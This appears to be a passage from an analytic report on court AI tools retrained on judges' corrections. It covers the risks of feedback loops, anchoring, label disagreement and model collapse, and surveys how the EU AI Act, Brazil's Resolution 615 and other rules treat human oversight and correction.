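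These are before-and-after results, but the models learned from existing court judgments, not from corrections to their own drafts. The test also treats whatever the court decided as correct.

Wu and colleagues later built a three-stage system. It first finds relevant laws and a similar case, then predicts the charge, applicable laws, prison term and fine, and finally has a second model write the judgment. In one theft case, the system predicted seven months in prison and a fine of 2,000 yuan. The court had imposed six months and the same fine.

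To test how much a human correction at that point could help, the researchers replaced the system's prediction with the court's actual decision and had the second model write the judgment from it. They report that the text improved significantly, particularly in how closely it resembled the real judgment.

No judge reviewed anything in this experiment. The replacement was always correct by definition, as if a reviewer had corrected every error and introduced none. The result is therefore an upper limit on what correction at this stage could achieve, and real judges would fall short of it. Part of the gain is also built into the test, because if the second model copies the correct prison terms it receives, it will score perfectly on them.

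The experiment also can't show learning across cases, because nobody retrained the models on the replacements. If a judge changed seven months to six in the theft case, that judgment would improve, but the system would make the same prediction for an identical case the next day. To test for learning, the researchers would have to train the models on a set of these replacements and then have the system predict new cases without help.

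Still, the design is practical for courts because a judge can check four predictions more quickly than a full judgment, and developers could use each correction as easily as a checklist answer.

### Training on preferences and experts' edits

Training on people's preferences has had some success with legal texts. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) tested it on models already trained on legal language and examples of good answers. Preference training could improve the legal accuracy of summaries but didn't produce similar improvements in the general quality of the Icelandic. The comparison separates the effect of preferences from that of ordinary fine-tuning, although the preferences didn't come from judges correcting drafts in their own cases.

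The closest study of learning from professional edits comes from medicine, where doctors revise AI-written notes before signing them. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial note-writing product and estimates that in over 45% of the edited notes, the clinician added something the model's input didn't support. The clinician may have seen a new laboratory result, for instance, or spoken to the patient's family.

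These real edits are confidential, so the researchers created artificial ones. Three small models wrote summaries of 5,821 hospital stays from a public dataset. A larger model, GPT-5.5, then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written. Experienced nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged them all reasonable.

Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. For one model, a score for matching medical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while its accuracy rating on a five-point scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94. The other two models showed the same pattern. The models had apparently learned to add the kind of detail clinicians add, without having the information to support it.

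Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 label each edit and undo those that the records didn't support. Models trained on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement and stayed about as faithful to the records as before. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for ten hospital stays. In 80% of cases, they considered the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. In 90%, they considered the summary from the model trained on the remaining edits at least as well supported as the original model's.

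The filter worked even though it was far from perfect. For one of the three models, the filter's decisions about whether the records supported an edit matched clinicians' judgments 78% of the time. GPT-5.5 both created and filtered the edits, which may have made the task easier than it would be with real edits, but the main results largely held when a different model did the filtering.

Courts would face a similar danger. A judge who adds a fact from the hearing improves the ruling, but a model trained on that edit may learn to invent such facts. Court staff could check whether each added fact appears in the file and exclude the edit from training if it doesn't. This only works if the court has kept the model's input, because the edited ruling doesn't show what that input was.

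Developers can also use edits without changing the model that writes. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), a second model learned from edited writing how to score texts, then chose among several versions by the first model. Experts ranked its choices best on average in fiction, non-fiction and marketing. Their preference was strongest for fiction, which made up most of the training data. Similarly, corrections in debt cases may improve drafts in family cases less than drafts in other debt cases.

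### Accuracy in courts before and after retraining

None of these experiments compared the performance of a working court AI system before and after developers retrained it on judges' corrections. The earlier accounts of FaXin, VICTOR, the AAA's AI Arbitrator and Learned Hand don't include such a comparison either.

The Los Angeles default-judgment tool has the best held-out test of the court tools described so far, but corrections by judges who had used it did not contribute to its accuracy.

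A simple before-and-after comparison could also overstate how much corrections helped. Learned Hand, for example, builds on models from other companies, which replace them every few months. If a court's tool had an error rate of 10% in January and 6% in December, a newer underlying model, an easier mix of cases, or a change to the tool's search might explain the whole difference.

To separate these causes, developers could take the newest underlying model and make two versions of the tool, one with the judges' corrections and one without. They would give both the same instructions and search, and run them on the same held-out cases. If the version without corrections made 60 errors in 1,000 cases and the version with them made 45, the corrections would have prevented about 15. Developers could run this test on closed cases, without showing either version's output to a judge.

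## Why training on corrections can make a system worse

A court's log contains judges' corrections and every output they left unchanged. Developers who train on the log must decide how to treat the unchanged outputs, and the easiest choice is to treat them as correct.

### Silence counted as approval

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. Judges read half of the outputs carefully and approve the rest without reading them. The half they read contains about 50 errors, and they fix 40 (80%). The other 60 errors, 10 overlooked and 50 never read, enter the training data as correct answers. If the judges change nothing else, they leave 960 outputs unchanged, so the recorded agreement rate is 96%, although the tool is right only 90% of the time.

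The harm depends on how the errors are spread. If they are scattered, correct labels on similar cases will mostly outweigh them. But suppose the tool makes the same mistake all 100 times, reading a late fee as the debtor's last payment and so giving the wrong date. The inputs don't distinguish the 40 files that judges corrected from the 60 they approved, so the supervised loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong date a probability of 60% and the right date 40%. A model that writes the likelier answer will then repeat the mistake in every such file.

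Training would fix this mistake only if judges corrected more than half of the wrong outputs. If they catch 80% of the errors in the files they read, they would have to read more than 62.5% of all files. If they read only a quarter because agreement is high, they will correct 20 errors, and agreement will rise to 98%.

The closest test of this mechanism is a simulation with hospital records. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether intensive-care patients would die within 48 hours, then retrained them on each new year's records. They assumed the worst case, in which every patient wrongly predicted to die was moved to palliative care and did die, so the wrong predictions matched the records. A model retrained on these records gets worse, while its score against the recorded outcomes can stay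 stable or even improve.

Models that could fit their training data more closely also fitted the false labels more closely. When the models started by wrongly flagging 20% of survivors, a four-layer network deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model, but at 10% the difference was unclear. The study didn't include language models, which are far larger.

The researchers also tested three software methods for finding the false labels, but none did better than chance on a set of credit records. Human correction looked more promising. A model with a 20% false-alarm rate and a simulated reviewer who corrected a random half of its errors deteriorated considerably less than a model that began with a 10% rate and had no reviewer. Even partial correction may therefore slow the decline, provided the corrections reach the training data.

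A trial in which nobody sees the predictions can't reveal this problem, because unseen predictions don't affect the records. A court could test a new tool this way for months, find it accurate, and discover the problem only after judges started to rely on it.

### Final texts anchored on the draft

Careful reading doesn't fully solve the problem, because anchoring may leave an edited draft partly the judge's view and partly the model's. Developers who train on the edited text treat all of it as the judge's view.

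Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far GPT-4's suggestions shift people's labels. They recruited 410 online workers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes, such as the reasons people gave for being vaccinated. In the main part of the experiment, five workers tagged each of 200 excerpts, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. The workers' tags had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's when they worked without its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions.

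The researchers then scored GPT-4's tags against the workers' tags. The score combines the share of GPT-4's tags that matched the workers' with the share of the workers' tags that GPT-4 found. It was 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against those who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, though GPT-4's answers were the same both times. A court that tests a drafting assistant against judges' edited drafts could report a similar improvement even if the assistant hadn't changed.

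The share of tags on which all five workers agreed also rose, from 8% without help to 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. Much of this agreement came from the shared suggestions, although developers often take such agreement as evidence that labels are reliable.

Some of the shift may have been improvement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people and language models label text together, found that the model sometimes spotted examples the human annotators had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues' workers were not experts, and their task allowed several plausible answers. A judge would probably be harder to sway than they were when checking a payment date, but perhaps not when deciding how to describe a witness's credibility.

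### Judges who disagree about the right answer

In nearly identical cases, two judges can make opposite corrections without either making a mistake. One changes "the delay was excusable" to "the delay was not excusable", and the other does the reverse. A model trained on both corrections learns to give each answer about half the time, or to give the answer of whichever judge handled more cases.

Such disagreement was common in a study of French court decisions, *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026). Legal experts read 1,015 passages, each paired with an article of the Civil Code, and decided whether the court had applied the article without naming it. Two experts agreed on 66.6% of the pairs. One answered yes half the time and the other two-thirds of the time, so they would have agreed on about 50% by answering at random at those rates. They were therefore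 only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is reported as a kappa of 0.33.

A third expert settled the 339 disputes and answered no in 92.6% of them. These disputed cases accounted for two-thirds of the wrong yes answers from the best combination of models. But they also made up 56% of all the pairs where the settled answer was no, so the models had only moderately more trouble where experts disagreed.

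The passages were also unusually hard, since the researchers kept only those that another language model had accepted. When the experts checked 100 passages that this model had rejected, two of them agreed on 98. Floro and colleagues compare the pattern to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between a legal concept's core of settled meaning and its penumbra of uncertain cases.

Agreement has been higher on some other legal questions and lower on others. Annotators in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.65 on whether a court decision was formalistic. Most of their disagreements were over cases with good grounds for either answer, and clear mistakes were rare. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts judged whether statements were prosecutable under Greek law, and their average agreement score was 0.19.

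What counts as a correct label depends on the question. A question about the date of the last payment has one right answer, which anyone with the file can check. When a case clearly falls under a legal rule, trained lawyers will usually give the same answer. In a borderline case, the law may permit two answers, and a single label mainly reflects who was asked. Storing the range of answers the law allows, or how many qualified people chose each one, would be more accurate.

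#### The judge, a panel or the appeal

| Who supplies the label | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The judge who decided the case | Knows the whole case, including the hearing | One person's view, formed after reading the draft |
| A panel that has not seen the draft | Independent, and shows how far lawyers agree | Takes several people's time and usually works from the file alone |
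| The appeal court | Has legal authority over the judge | Sees few cases, and unusual ones |

Appeal results can be misleading training labels, even though a higher court has reviewed the decisions, because parties choose which cases to appeal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 judgments are wrong, and the losing parties appeal 30 of those and 20 of the sound ones. If the appeal court decides every case correctly, it will reverse 60% of the judgments it sees, although only 10% of all judgments are wrong. If developers treat the other 950 judgments as right because nobody appealed, 70 wrong ones will enter the training data as correct.

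Which decisions get appealed also depends on who can afford to appeal and who takes part in the case. Few errors in Los Angeles debt cases are likely to reach a higher court, since hardly any defendants respond to the claim. An unsuccessful appeal also doesn't prove that the judge gave the best answer. Appeal courts often uphold a trial judge's reasonable findings of fact and discretionary choices, so they might have upheld the opposite decision too.

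A reversal can also be hard to turn into a training label. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes an appeal from Mississippi about limits on teaching diversity in public schools. The trial court had issued a temporary restraining order that cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people. A law clerk had used generative AI, and the court called the errors clerical. In October 2026 the federal appeals court for the region vacated a preliminary injunction in the case and sent the case to a different judge. It found that the trial court had ignored and manipulated the governing law, and that an observer might question the trial court's impartiality. "Vacated" would be a poor label for the restraining order, because it applies to the injunction and doesn't identify which sentences in the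 order were wrong.

### A few active correctors

Some judges will report every flaw they notice and others almost none. If five judges in a court of 50 recorded 200 corrections each and the other 45 recorded ten each, those five would supply 69% of the corrections. If they are strict about late claims, the tool will learn to be strict too.

No study appears to have measured whether training on corrections makes a court tool worse. The nearest evidence comes from *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), in which models that kept learning from one annotator's answers came to reflect that person's choices. After only 40 new examples, each personal model made at least ten predictions that differed from those of a model that stayed unchanged. Annotators given the unchanged model's suggestions still corrected many of them for certain kinds of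 posts, so suggestions don't always override people's own views. But each personal model advised only the person who had trained it, whereas a shared court tool could reproduce one judge's habits in everyone's drafts.

The judges who correct a system most often aren't necessarily the most skilled, and the same was true of the bail judges who overrode their tool most often.

#### Whether one judge should steer another's tool

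Judicial independence includes independence from other judges, apart from those whose rulings are binding. A trial judge may find a colleague's reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. When the colleague's corrections train a shared tool, they influence other judges without giving them any reasoning to examine. If a draft treats late claims strictly because five people in the same building corrected earlier drafts that way, neither the judge who reads it nor the parties can see where that strictness came from.

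The argument for sharing corrections is consistency. Two tenants with the same arrears and excuse should not get different results because they had different judges. A shared tool might reduce unexplained differences like those Angelova and colleagues found in bail decisions. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts consistency with whether people accept the result. It lists over-reliance and unclear responsibility among the concerns about the Shenzhen system.

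Consistency is valuable only if the shared answer is sound. A mistake in a shared tool can affect the whole court's cases, not just one judge's. Uniform drafts could also hide a real disagreement about the law. When trial judges openly reach different answers, a higher court has a reason to settle the question, with arguments from both sides.

Sharing corrections among judges makes the most sense when there is one right answer, as with a misread date or a repealed statute. Few judges would see a corrected date as an intrusion on their independence. For discretionary questions, a court could keep each judge's preferences in that judge's own version of the tool, or require a panel to approve a correction before it reaches everyone. Personal versions protect independence but preserve the differences between judges, and each version might become better at reproducing what its judge already thinks.

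### Changes in the law

A judge's correct label can become outdated when the law changes. Suppose a legislature cuts the time limit for debt claims from four years to three. The log has 5,000 older cases in which a claim brought after three and a half years was on time, and 200 new ones in which it was late. A model could learn to tell the two groups apart by filing date, but only if it receives the date and sees enough new cases. Otherwise it will keep applying the old rule, because the older labels outnumber the newer ones.

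Deleting the old records can make the silence problem worse. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, frequent updates did no extra harm when the developers kept the original training data, but did more harm when they kept only the most recent records, because false labels then made up a larger share of the data. In a court, the oldest judgments may be the only ones that judges wrote before they had the tool. Removing only the labels that the new law affects is safer.

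### Outputs that shape later judgments

A tool can also change the judgments that developers later use to train it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, uses the term performative prediction for cases where making a prediction can change reality. Suppose a tool recommends seven months in prison for a type of theft, and judges who would have imposed six months follow the recommendation. Their judgments enter the next training set and make the recommendation look accurate. Risk scores have the related problem of selective labels.

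*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in a model's sample seem to confirm its predictions while the wider population contradicts them. For example, a sentencing tool could look accurate in the courts that use it but predict sentences poorly elsewhere.

Acting on a correct prediction can also make its label wrong. A Toronto hospital uses a model called CHARTwatch to warn staff when a patient may be about to deteriorate. If doctors act on a correct warning and the patient recovers, the record makes the warning look false. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to estimate how much retraining would harm the model. Each round caused a loss of less than 2% on a standard measure of how well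 the model ranks patients by risk, but the losses added up. Retraining without the patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate seemed to help.

#### Whether repeated training corrects itself

A small amount of independent judgment can, in theory, pull a model back towards the right answer. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes that depend partly on something the model doesn't influence and partly on the model's own prediction. In a simple version for sentencing:

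next recommendation = α × (the judges' independent view) + β × (the current recommendation)

Here α is the weight of the judges' own view and β is the weight of the tool's recommendation. Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, so judges mostly follow the tool. If they would impose six months on their own and the tool recommends seven, the next version will recommend 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.9 months. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the recommendation falls to about 6.35 months after ten rounds and 6.1 after 22. If judges copy the tool completely, α is 0 and β is 1, and the recommendation stays at seven months.

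Hardt also proves that a suitable penalty on large predictions can keep training stable when the model's influence is much stronger than this. But his main results assume enough data to ignore chance. For them to hold in a court, judges would also have to keep an independent view. A judge who has spent ten years reading the tool's recommendations may no longer have their own sense of what a theft deserves. And even if judges do stay independent, training will converge on any mistake they share.

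The law may be changing at the same time. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study when repeated retraining can keep up with both the changes a model causes and changes from outside. Hardt shows that when outside conditions and the model's influence both vary, we can no longer tell how strong that influence was by comparing successive versions of the model. If sentences rose after a new statute, a court couldn't tell from the model's history how much the tool had contributed.

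#### Training on text that models wrote

Training drafting assistants on judgments they helped write creates a further problem. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own text can lose variety and eventually produce text that no longer resembles the original data, an effect called model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the effect with a die. Ten rolls will include no 2 about 16% of the time, and a new die built from those results would never show a 2.

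Rare legal arguments could disappear in the same way. If a defence applies in one debt case in 1,000, a random set of 500 cases has about a 61% chance of not including it. A model trained only on drafts from such a set might never raise the defence again, and the debtors who needed it probably wouldn't know it was missing.

Later work has made the danger look more manageable. As *Technohybridism* (2026) recounts, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by adding model-written text to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it. Hardt's analysis gives a similar result but shows that keeping all the data can make recovery slow. If each round uses only new data, and a tenth of it is real, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error. If developers also keep all the earlier text, the new real data make up an ever smaller share of the total,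 and the total number of rounds must grow about 1,000-fold each time the error is halved.

Human selection doesn't necessarily preserve variety. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes research in which people's preferences grew stronger with each round of selection and training. Judges who always choose the most confident of several drafts could gradually train a system to express no doubt.

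Average accuracy may not reveal such a drift. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) simulated 90 rounds of training on images, some of which the model had labelled itself. When the model labelled half of the new images, accuracy rose by 2.4% because the training set grew tenfold. Over the same rounds, the model's tendency to label too many images as dogs also increased.

The loop can run without any retraining. A drafting assistant that searches earlier judgments may find passages it wrote and treat them as authority. Judges may also repeat its phrases in their own writing. How far this has gone in courts is unclear. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that only 2.7% of judges who responded to the Northwestern survey used AI to edit documents filed in cases, and still fewer used it to draft them. The share of judgments that contain model-written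 text is probably much higher in Shenzhen, where the system handles almost all civil and commercial cases.

Training text from outside the courts can also contain AI writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The same study found that a detector used without statistical correction greatly overstated how much AI text existed before chatbots were common. Developers who used such a detector to remove AI text from a collection of judgments would therefore also discard some that judges had written themselves.

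### Repairs and their costs

Independent labels on a random sample address both silence and anchoring. If qualified people label 200 random outputs without seeing the tool's answers, a court with the 90% accurate tool should get an estimate between about 86% and 94%, well below the misleading 96%. Having three people label each case would take about 140 hours at the pace of the Los Angeles research assistants. *WhoSaidIt* used a less laborious method, in which annotators gave their own answer before they saw the model's. Adam and colleagues recommend something similar for doctors, who would record an opinion before and after seeing the prediction. They suggest doing this for a random fraction of patients because it takes up doctors' time.

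Training only on outputs that judges read would solve the problem in the late-fee example. Those 500 outputs include 40 corrections and only 10 false approvals, so the model would learn the right date. But the court would lose 450 correct but unread approvals as training examples. It would also need to know which outputs judges had read. A record of opened pages shows only that somebody opened them, and judges may resent the monitoring. If judges read mainly suspicious files, the remaining data will contain too few ordinary cases.

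A court can keep disagreement in the data by storing every reviewer's answer instead of only the majority's. If three of five lawyers would excuse a delay, the model can be trained to predict a 60% chance that a lawyer would excuse it, and the tool can warn the judge that the point is disputed. This requires several labels per case, and a draft order still has to reach one result. Ranking may suit disputed questions better than yes-or-no labels. When Floro and colleagues ranked passages by how many models accepted them, 76% of the top 200 were right, compared with 44% of the whole collection. A lawyer could use such a list as a starting point for research.

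Dating the labels helps developers find answers that a new statute or ruling has made outdated. Labels need the date of the law the judge applied, which may differ from the date of the judgment when an old rule still governs old debts. A lawyer still has to work out which labels each change affects.

A fixed test set is a held-out test that developers reuse for every version of the tool. *AQuA* (2023) notes that label errors in test data can make evaluations unreliable and lead developers to choose the wrong model, so the test set's answers need careful checking. The results should also be broken down by type of error, because the average can improve while a bias grows. Developers who run the same test many times will start to tune the tool to it, so someone else should hold the cases. When the law changes, that person has to relabel the affected cases and run the old version again so that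 its scores can be compared with the new version's.

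## What the law requires of review and of systems that keep learning

Independent labels, fixed test sets and planted errors cost money, so many courts will use them only if a rule requires it. The rules on court AI range from binding EU legislation to advice that a judge may ignore. Three questions show how far each one supports a correction loop:

- Must a person be able to override the system?
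- Must anyone show that overriding works, meaning that reviewers catch errors without spoiling too many right answers?
- Must corrections lead to a change in the system?

Nearly all the rules require that judges be free to depart from the AI's output. None clearly requires a court to measure how well its judges catch errors. Only the EU and Brazil have binding duties that could lead from a judge's correction to a change in the system, and those duties apply only to serious faults.

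### The EU AI Act

#### Which court tools are high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including tools that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to specific facts. A European version of the Los Angeles tool, which marks debt claims as filed in time or too late, would fit that description. The Act's introduction excludes purely administrative work that doesn't affect individual cases, so software that removes names from judgments would not be high-risk.

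Article 6(3) also exempts a listed tool that poses no significant risk to people's rights and only does one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving work that a person has already finished
- comparing decisions with earlier patterns, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment that a person will make

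The Act's examples of preparation include indexing, searching and translating files. Software that finds every page with a payment date might therefore be exempt, while software that decides which payment starts the time limit probably would not be. Software that searches for similar cases lies somewhere in between. The provider, usually the company that develops the tool, assesses for itself whether the tool is exempt and has to document that assessment. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on how to make this distinction.

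The exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people, so a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending stays high-risk. Article 5 bans such a score if it predicts crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include court tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

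#### What Article 14 requires of oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

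A court could meet much of this with a clear screen, a training course and an override button, though whether judges would then be overseeing the system "effectively" is open to argument. If attorneys have four minutes for a 55-page file and miss most planted errors, their oversight is hardly effective, however clear the screen is. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and it does not require reviewers to be tested. Article 15 does require the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy. A provider could therefore report that a tool is right 93% of the time without anyone knowing what share of its errors judges catch.

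#### Feedback loops

Article 15(4), the provision closest to the problems described in the previous section, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its future inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loop that remains. One such loop would arise if a tool mistook late fees for payments and then trained on orders that judges had approved without reading.

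The Act's introduction describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A tool that developers retrain by hand twice a year may fall outside that description, although its training data could contain the same false approvals. Article 10 partly addresses this by requiring developers to examine training data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. Neither article specifies a remedy, so a provider could choose independent labels on a random sample or something much weaker.

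#### Planned changes and substantial modifications

Before release, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For court tools, the provider does this check itself. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", meaning either a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or any change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

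For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Suppose a provider documents a plan to update a debt tool every month, using only corrections that two lawyers have confirmed, and to reject any version that does worse on a held-out test. Updates within that plan would not need a new assessment. Using the same tool to recommend prison terms would need one, because that would be a new purpose. An unplanned instruction to ignore late fees probably wouldn't need one unless it affected compliance.

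A court that makes a substantial modification to a tool takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. This could discourage courts from retraining tools on their judges' corrections, or encourage them to leave the retraining to the company that sold the tool.

Article 111(2) gives courts a further reason to leave an old tool alone. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply come under them only if their design changes significantly, so a court that keeps improving its tool could face more duties than one that leaves it unchanged. In the 2024 text, this difference lasts only until August 2030, the deadline for systems for public authorities to comply in any case.

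#### Monitoring after release

High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for a court, since an appeal may take years to expose an error. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Judges' corrections would be an obvious source, but the article doesn't require courts to record them in any particular form. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, notes that the Commission still has to publish guidance on this monitoring.

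Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. A single wrong payment date would rarely prove noncompliance, but hundreds of corrections of the same mistake might if somebody counted them.

### Brazil's Resolution 615

Brazil's rules deal specifically with courts. The National Council of Justice's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) allows courts to use AI only if judges can correct it. Article 10 bans systems whose results people cannot review or change. It also bans systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as part of a court's reasoning. This would apparently rule out using risk scores as American judges do.

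Articles 19 and 20 prohibit language models from deciding cases without the judge's guidance, interpretation, verification and review, and they leave the judge fully responsible for the decision. Under Article 32, users must be able to examine the generated content and the data behind it, see the system's premises and method, and make corrections. Article 34 requires court software to let the judge modify any AI output where appropriate.

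#### What courts must record

For high-risk tools, Article 13 requires a record of how much human supervision contributed to the results and, where technically possible, automatic logs so that the court can assess accuracy. Drafting support counts as low-risk as long as the judge supervises it, gives the instructions, especially on the merits, and controls the final version. A tool that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk. A draft order refusing a late debt claim could be low-risk or high-risk, depending on whether the judge or the software first determined that the claim was late.

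When generative AI helps to write a judicial act, Article 19 lets the judge choose whether to mention its use in the decision, but the court's internal system must record that use automatically. In the debt case, the record would show that AI helped with the order, but not necessarily that the judge changed March 2021 to March 2020, because the resolution doesn't require courts to keep the draft with the signed text.

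#### When a fault must lead to a change

High-risk tools need regular audits and continuous monitoring, and a national committee can set a deadline for correcting any breach of the rules. If a court finds discriminatory bias, Article 8 requires it to take corrective measures, such as suspending or repairing the tool, and to abandon the tool if it can't remove the bias. Article 42 gives courts 72 hours to report an "adverse event", including its causes and the steps taken to fix it. The definition covers incidents that harm the system's operation, data security or the service, so a wrong date that the judge caught before signing probably doesn't qualify.

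The resolution permits training on data from judges, with limits. A company under contract to a court needs a legal basis in data protection law, and sealed material must be anonymised at the source. Courts must keep a copy of the data behind each important version of a model, normally for at least a year after replacing that version. This would help auditors trace a harmful correction. But contracted systems must offer privacy protections that can include not storing prompts, and a court that used this option could lose the input developers need to understand the correction.

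#### Criticism that review may become a formality

Soares and da Silva, in *Decisões humanas, inteligência artificial e a Resolução n. 615/2025*, argue that these rules deal well with a machine openly replacing the judge but poorly with a judge who gradually stops deliberating. Fast answers, apparent accuracy and pressure to meet targets could reduce review to a click. An audit log would show that the judge used the system, but not how much the judge relied on it. They call for verifiable criteria for meaningful supervision.

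The gap they identify is real, but their argument rests on legal analysis and social theory, not on observations of Brazilian judges, so it can't show how common the problem is. Article 13's record of human supervision could narrow that gap for high-risk tools, but only if it contains more than a note that a judge approved the output. Blind re-decisions or planted errors would show how common the problem is, and the resolution doesn't prevent the committee from adding them to its audit protocol.

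### Rules elsewhere

In China, the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinion lets users decline AI assistance and limits AI to an assisting role however far the technology advances. It also calls for systems that people can test and verify, but it sets no test of judges' review. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep its "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Judges' formal freedom to disagree with AI may have little effect if, as Ferrari and colleagues report, disagreements with FaXin count in performance reviews.

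In *State v. Loomis*, the leading American case, Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its workings secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the score must also carry warnings, including that it describes groups, not individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The court thus allowed a tool without local validation and relied on judges to handle its weaknesses. The warnings mention the need to monitor and readjust such tools, but the ruling didn't make continued use depend on a test.

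Pakistan's Supreme Court took a similar view of the judge's role in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed* (2025). It welcomed AI as an aid but not as a substitute for judicial reasoning, and recommended that other judicial bodies draft detailed guidelines. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025), which advise courts but have no legal force of their own, include human oversight and auditability among their principles.

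Quebec's courts adopted stricter advice in August 2026, after a report that a decision had cited fake cases. The Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* recommend that judges not use generative AI to analyse evidence, decide outcomes or write reasons. Judges may use it for tasks such as a purely descriptive summary of testimony, but must check the result against their notes, the recording or another original source. An optional checklist includes questions about whether the judge formed an analysis before consulting the tool, kept a record of that analysis, and can reject any suggestion without giving a reason. Having to give reasons adds work, which can discourage corrections.

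The Quebec guidelines also prevent almost all corrections by judges from being used to train the AI. Because the courts have no approved tool of their own, judges should make sure that nothing they enter can train the system, and should not give it draft judgments. This protects confidential deliberations, but a judge who finds the same error every week cannot train the tool to avoid it.

| Rule | Must a person be able to override? | Must anyone show that overriding works? | Must corrections change the system? |
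|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk tools | Yes | Oversight must be effective, but there is no set test | Only if they reveal a breach of the Act |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Yes | No, audits focus on the system | Only if they reveal bias or another breach |
| China's 2022 opinion | Yes, as guidance | No | No |
| *State v. Loomis* | Yes | No | No |
| Pakistan's 2025 judgment | Yes, in principle | No | No |
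| UNESCO's guidelines | Yes, as advice | No set test | No binding duty |
| Quebec's guidelines | Yes, as advice | No | No, and inputs should not train the tool |

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk tool. The documents rarely cited evidence that oversight protects anyone. Those that discussed research on how people use algorithms usually expressed doubts, particularly about people relying too heavily on them.

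He argues that oversight leaves many of an algorithm's faults in place, because research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the rules expect of them. He also argues that having a human reviewer makes the algorithm look safe, so a government can adopt a tool that it would otherwise have to reject. *Loomis* can be read this way, because the judge's discretion helped to justify using a score that nobody had validated locally. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who failed to catch it.

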